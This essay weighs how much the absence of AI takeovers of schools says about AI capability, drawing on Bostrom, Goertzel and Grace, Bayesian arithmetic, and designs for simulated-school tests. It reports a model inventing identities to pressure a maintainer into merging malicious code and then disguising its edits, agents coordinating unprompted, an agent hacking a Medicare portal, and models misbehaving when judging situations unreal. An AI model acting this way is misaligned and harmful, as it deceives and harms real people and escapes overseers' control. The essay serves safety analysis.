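The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to Bostrom in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon gets complicated. A post co-written by Stuart Armstrong describes a stronger version, the "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them before it becomes capable of deceiving anyone. If that is right, we should expect a few botched takeovers of schools or companies before any successful ones, so a period without any attempts is good news. But if Bostrom is right, we would also see no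 attempts shortly before a disaster.

An AI would have to pass through a stage when it was ambitious but not yet good at hiding its ambition. Bostrom's and Goertzel's predictions differ mainly in how long that stage would last and how obvious the AI's behaviour would be. If the stage lasted one afternoon during training, people might not notice it.

### A little influence now

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Grace questions whether an AI would have to choose between hiding and taking everything. She points out that human tastes change all the time, so an AI with unusual values could promote them openly. For example, an AI that loved red vertical stripes near the letter X could design a logo with them, or coin a slang word and hope it caught on. An AI that talked to billions of people every day could also gently imply that the best people already liked stripes.

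Grace sees no special bonus for taking over the whole world. An AI that took over 1% of it might expect to get something like 1% of the future. For an AI more powerful than she is but not powerful enough to take over the world, she guesses that spreading its values openly would usually work better than keeping quiet and hoping for total power. If so, AIs with strange goals should be fairly easy to spot. She says she hasn't thought the idea through at length.

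One reader objected that developers would notice an AI pushing its own values and train it to stop. Only AIs that never showed their unusual goals would then keep them, so most AIs would have either almost no power of their own or a great deal. Another reader argued that an AI need not choose between gaining some influence now and planning to take over later, since it could use the early influence to collect money and followers.

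A third reader thought taking over a small part of the world was normal, because people do it whenever they earn money and buy property. A very capable AI might do the same by getting rich. Somebody answered that an AI with unlimited ambitions might stake all its wealth on a 0.1% chance of something much bigger, and the reply was that gamblers like that tend to go bankrupt.

In a separate discussion, one participant argued that weak AIs will probably make the first takeover attempts because they will exist before strong ones. Another suggested that those first AIs might be especially bad at planning. Together these points give some support to Goertzel, because a poor planner may not realise that it should wait.

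I find Grace's argument persuasive about influence but not about schools. An AI that wanted children to draw red stripes would get much further by publishing free worksheets than by removing a principal. So even if she is right, the lack of school takeovers is unsurprising. It would mean more if we never saw an AI openly campaigning for something odd.

### What seeing nothing is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the quiet should change our minds. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that some AI is able to take over a school, and then see no takeover. If it is unable, seeing nothing is certain. If it is able, let *q* be the chance that we see nothing anyway. Then

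chance that it is able, given that we saw nothing = 0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8).

If able AIs stay quiet 70% of the time, the answer is 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15%, so seeing nothing has barely changed our minds. If they stay quiet only 10% of the time, it is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2%. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones. Two people could therefore reasonably disagree about what an uneventful year means, because one expects a capable AI to wait and the other expects it to act.

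The lower figure is right only if we would notice every takeover. If able AIs stay quiet 10% of the time and we miss half of the takeovers that do happen, we would see nothing from an able AI 55% of the time. Seeing nothing would then lower the chance that the AI is able only to 12%.

More years without a takeover may not add much evidence either. If an AI capable of a takeover decided each year whether to attempt one, with a 70% chance of waiting each time, ten quiet years would leave less than a 1% chance that the AI was capable. But if 70% of capable AIs had a settled policy of waiting, the chance would still be about 15% after ten years.

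The absence of *failed* takeovers can even be a bad sign, because an AI that can't take over a school may be more likely to reveal itself by trying. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is able to take over a school. Suppose also that an able AI would stay quiet 70% of the time, while an unable one would make a visible, botched attempt half the time. If we see nothing, the chance that the AI is able rises to 26%, since 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.4) ≈ 0.26.

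The absence of school takeovers is weaker evidence that AI couldn't take over the world if some AIs could take over the world but not a school. Suppose the 20% is instead the chance that an AI could take over the world, and half of the AIs that could do so would be unable to take over a school, perhaps because they are good only at virology. Even if the other half held back from taking over a school only 10% of the time, seeing no school takeovers would lower the chance to 12%, compared with 2% if every AI that could take over the world could also take over a school.

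### A maintainer and a Medicare portal

There may have been no AI takeovers of schools in 2026, but AIs did act without authorisation elsewhere. In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It found that in ten of the runs, an AI took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to the company's own Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs.

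In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the AI edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

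This is the closest any of these AIs came to controlling an institution, and it was still a long way off. Mythos 5 tried to get one decision from one person and failed. If it had succeeded, its code could have done a lot of damage, but the maintainers would still have been running the project. Of the five degrees of control over a school, the nearest is secret steering, and Mythos 5 tried to steer only a single decision. AISI warns that several of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that people's alertness stopped them rather than any technical barrier.

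One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, so this is a small piece of evidence that copies of an AI can start working together on their own.

AISI concluded that Mythos 5 was trying to finish the exercise, and it doesn't seem to have been seeking power. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others it behaved the same way even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. An AI might likewise try to take over part of a school as a way of doing its job, for example if a district told it to raise attendance and the principal kept overruling it.

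In the other incident, in Australia, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute early on June 19. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its own response.

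The agent broke into a system, which is the lowest of the five degrees. It couldn't decide who received Medicare payments or what the agency's staff did. Matthew Lane took far more from PowerSchool, and he didn't control a school either.

The delay in reporting the hack is more worrying than the hack itself. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, and it emailed the Australian agency on September 10. The agency's security team didn't see the email until the following afternoon. The agency was therefore not told about the break-in for nearly twelve weeks, and anyone following the news in July would have thought nothing had happened. A school takeover would be harder to miss than a hacked statistics portal, but an AI quietly giving a principal doctored figures might be just as easy to miss.

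Both incidents fit Goertzel's prediction better than Bostrom's, because the AIs misbehaved while they were still weak enough for people to stop them. This is only mildly reassuring, because an AI that waited until it was stronger would not have appeared in either report.

### A pretend school

Testing an AI in a simulated school would remove one source of doubt, because the testers could watch everything it did. They would still have to decide whether to test its abilities or how it chooses to behave. According to AISI, finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a much harder scientific problem than measuring its abilities.

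The backward argument needs a test of ability, so the testers would have to tell the AI to take over the school and get it to try as hard as it could. To find out whether it would try unprompted, they would need a separate experiment in which the AI had an ordinary job, such as drawing up the timetable, and some reason to want more control.

They would also need to measure control itself. A school runs smoothly when everyone agrees, so the useful cases are decisions on which the AI and the board disagree:

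control gained = (share of disputed decisions that go the AI's way) − (share that would have gone that way without it).

If the AI got its way in 60% of disputes, but 45% would have turned out the same way without it, its influence added 15 percentage points, which is hardly a takeover. The simulation would need to last at least a term, with staff who remember what the AI told them, compare notes and can phone the police. Otherwise, the testers would be measuring how well the AI does in a conversation.

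One run wouldn't be enough to show that an AI doesn't take unauthorised action. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. If runs were independent, a single run would miss behaviour that common 79% of the time, and ten runs would miss it about 10% of the time. It would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 runs. A success rate that low would be alarming for an AI trying to take over the world, even though we would hardly call an AI good at taking over a school if it succeeded that rarely.

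We also can't easily tell what an AI believes about a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the original exercise. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

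Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that its situation isn't real. Good behaviour deserves more suspicion. An AI that thinks it is in a pretend school might leave the principal alone because, like Bostrom's AI, it expects to be evaluated.

Nobody seems to have published a test in which an AI tries to seize a simulated school. The closest tests use other simulated institutions. AISI gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, the job of coding assistant at a simulated AI company and tested whether they would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. Andon Labs has AIs run simulated businesses, which is more like running a school, but the AI starts out in charge.

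One forum proposal would give an AI a reason to attempt a takeover. Its designers would make the AI want, above all, to run a harmless program that prints "I Win" and shuts the AI down. To run it, the AI would need a secret code, which it could get only by persuading someone to share it or by breaking the rules. The designers could then watch repeated treacherous turns without the usual consequences, although an AI might do real damage while trying to get the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and that would apply here too. In a pretend school, the testers could release the code only after the AI had set the timetable and budget for a whole term against the board's wishes.
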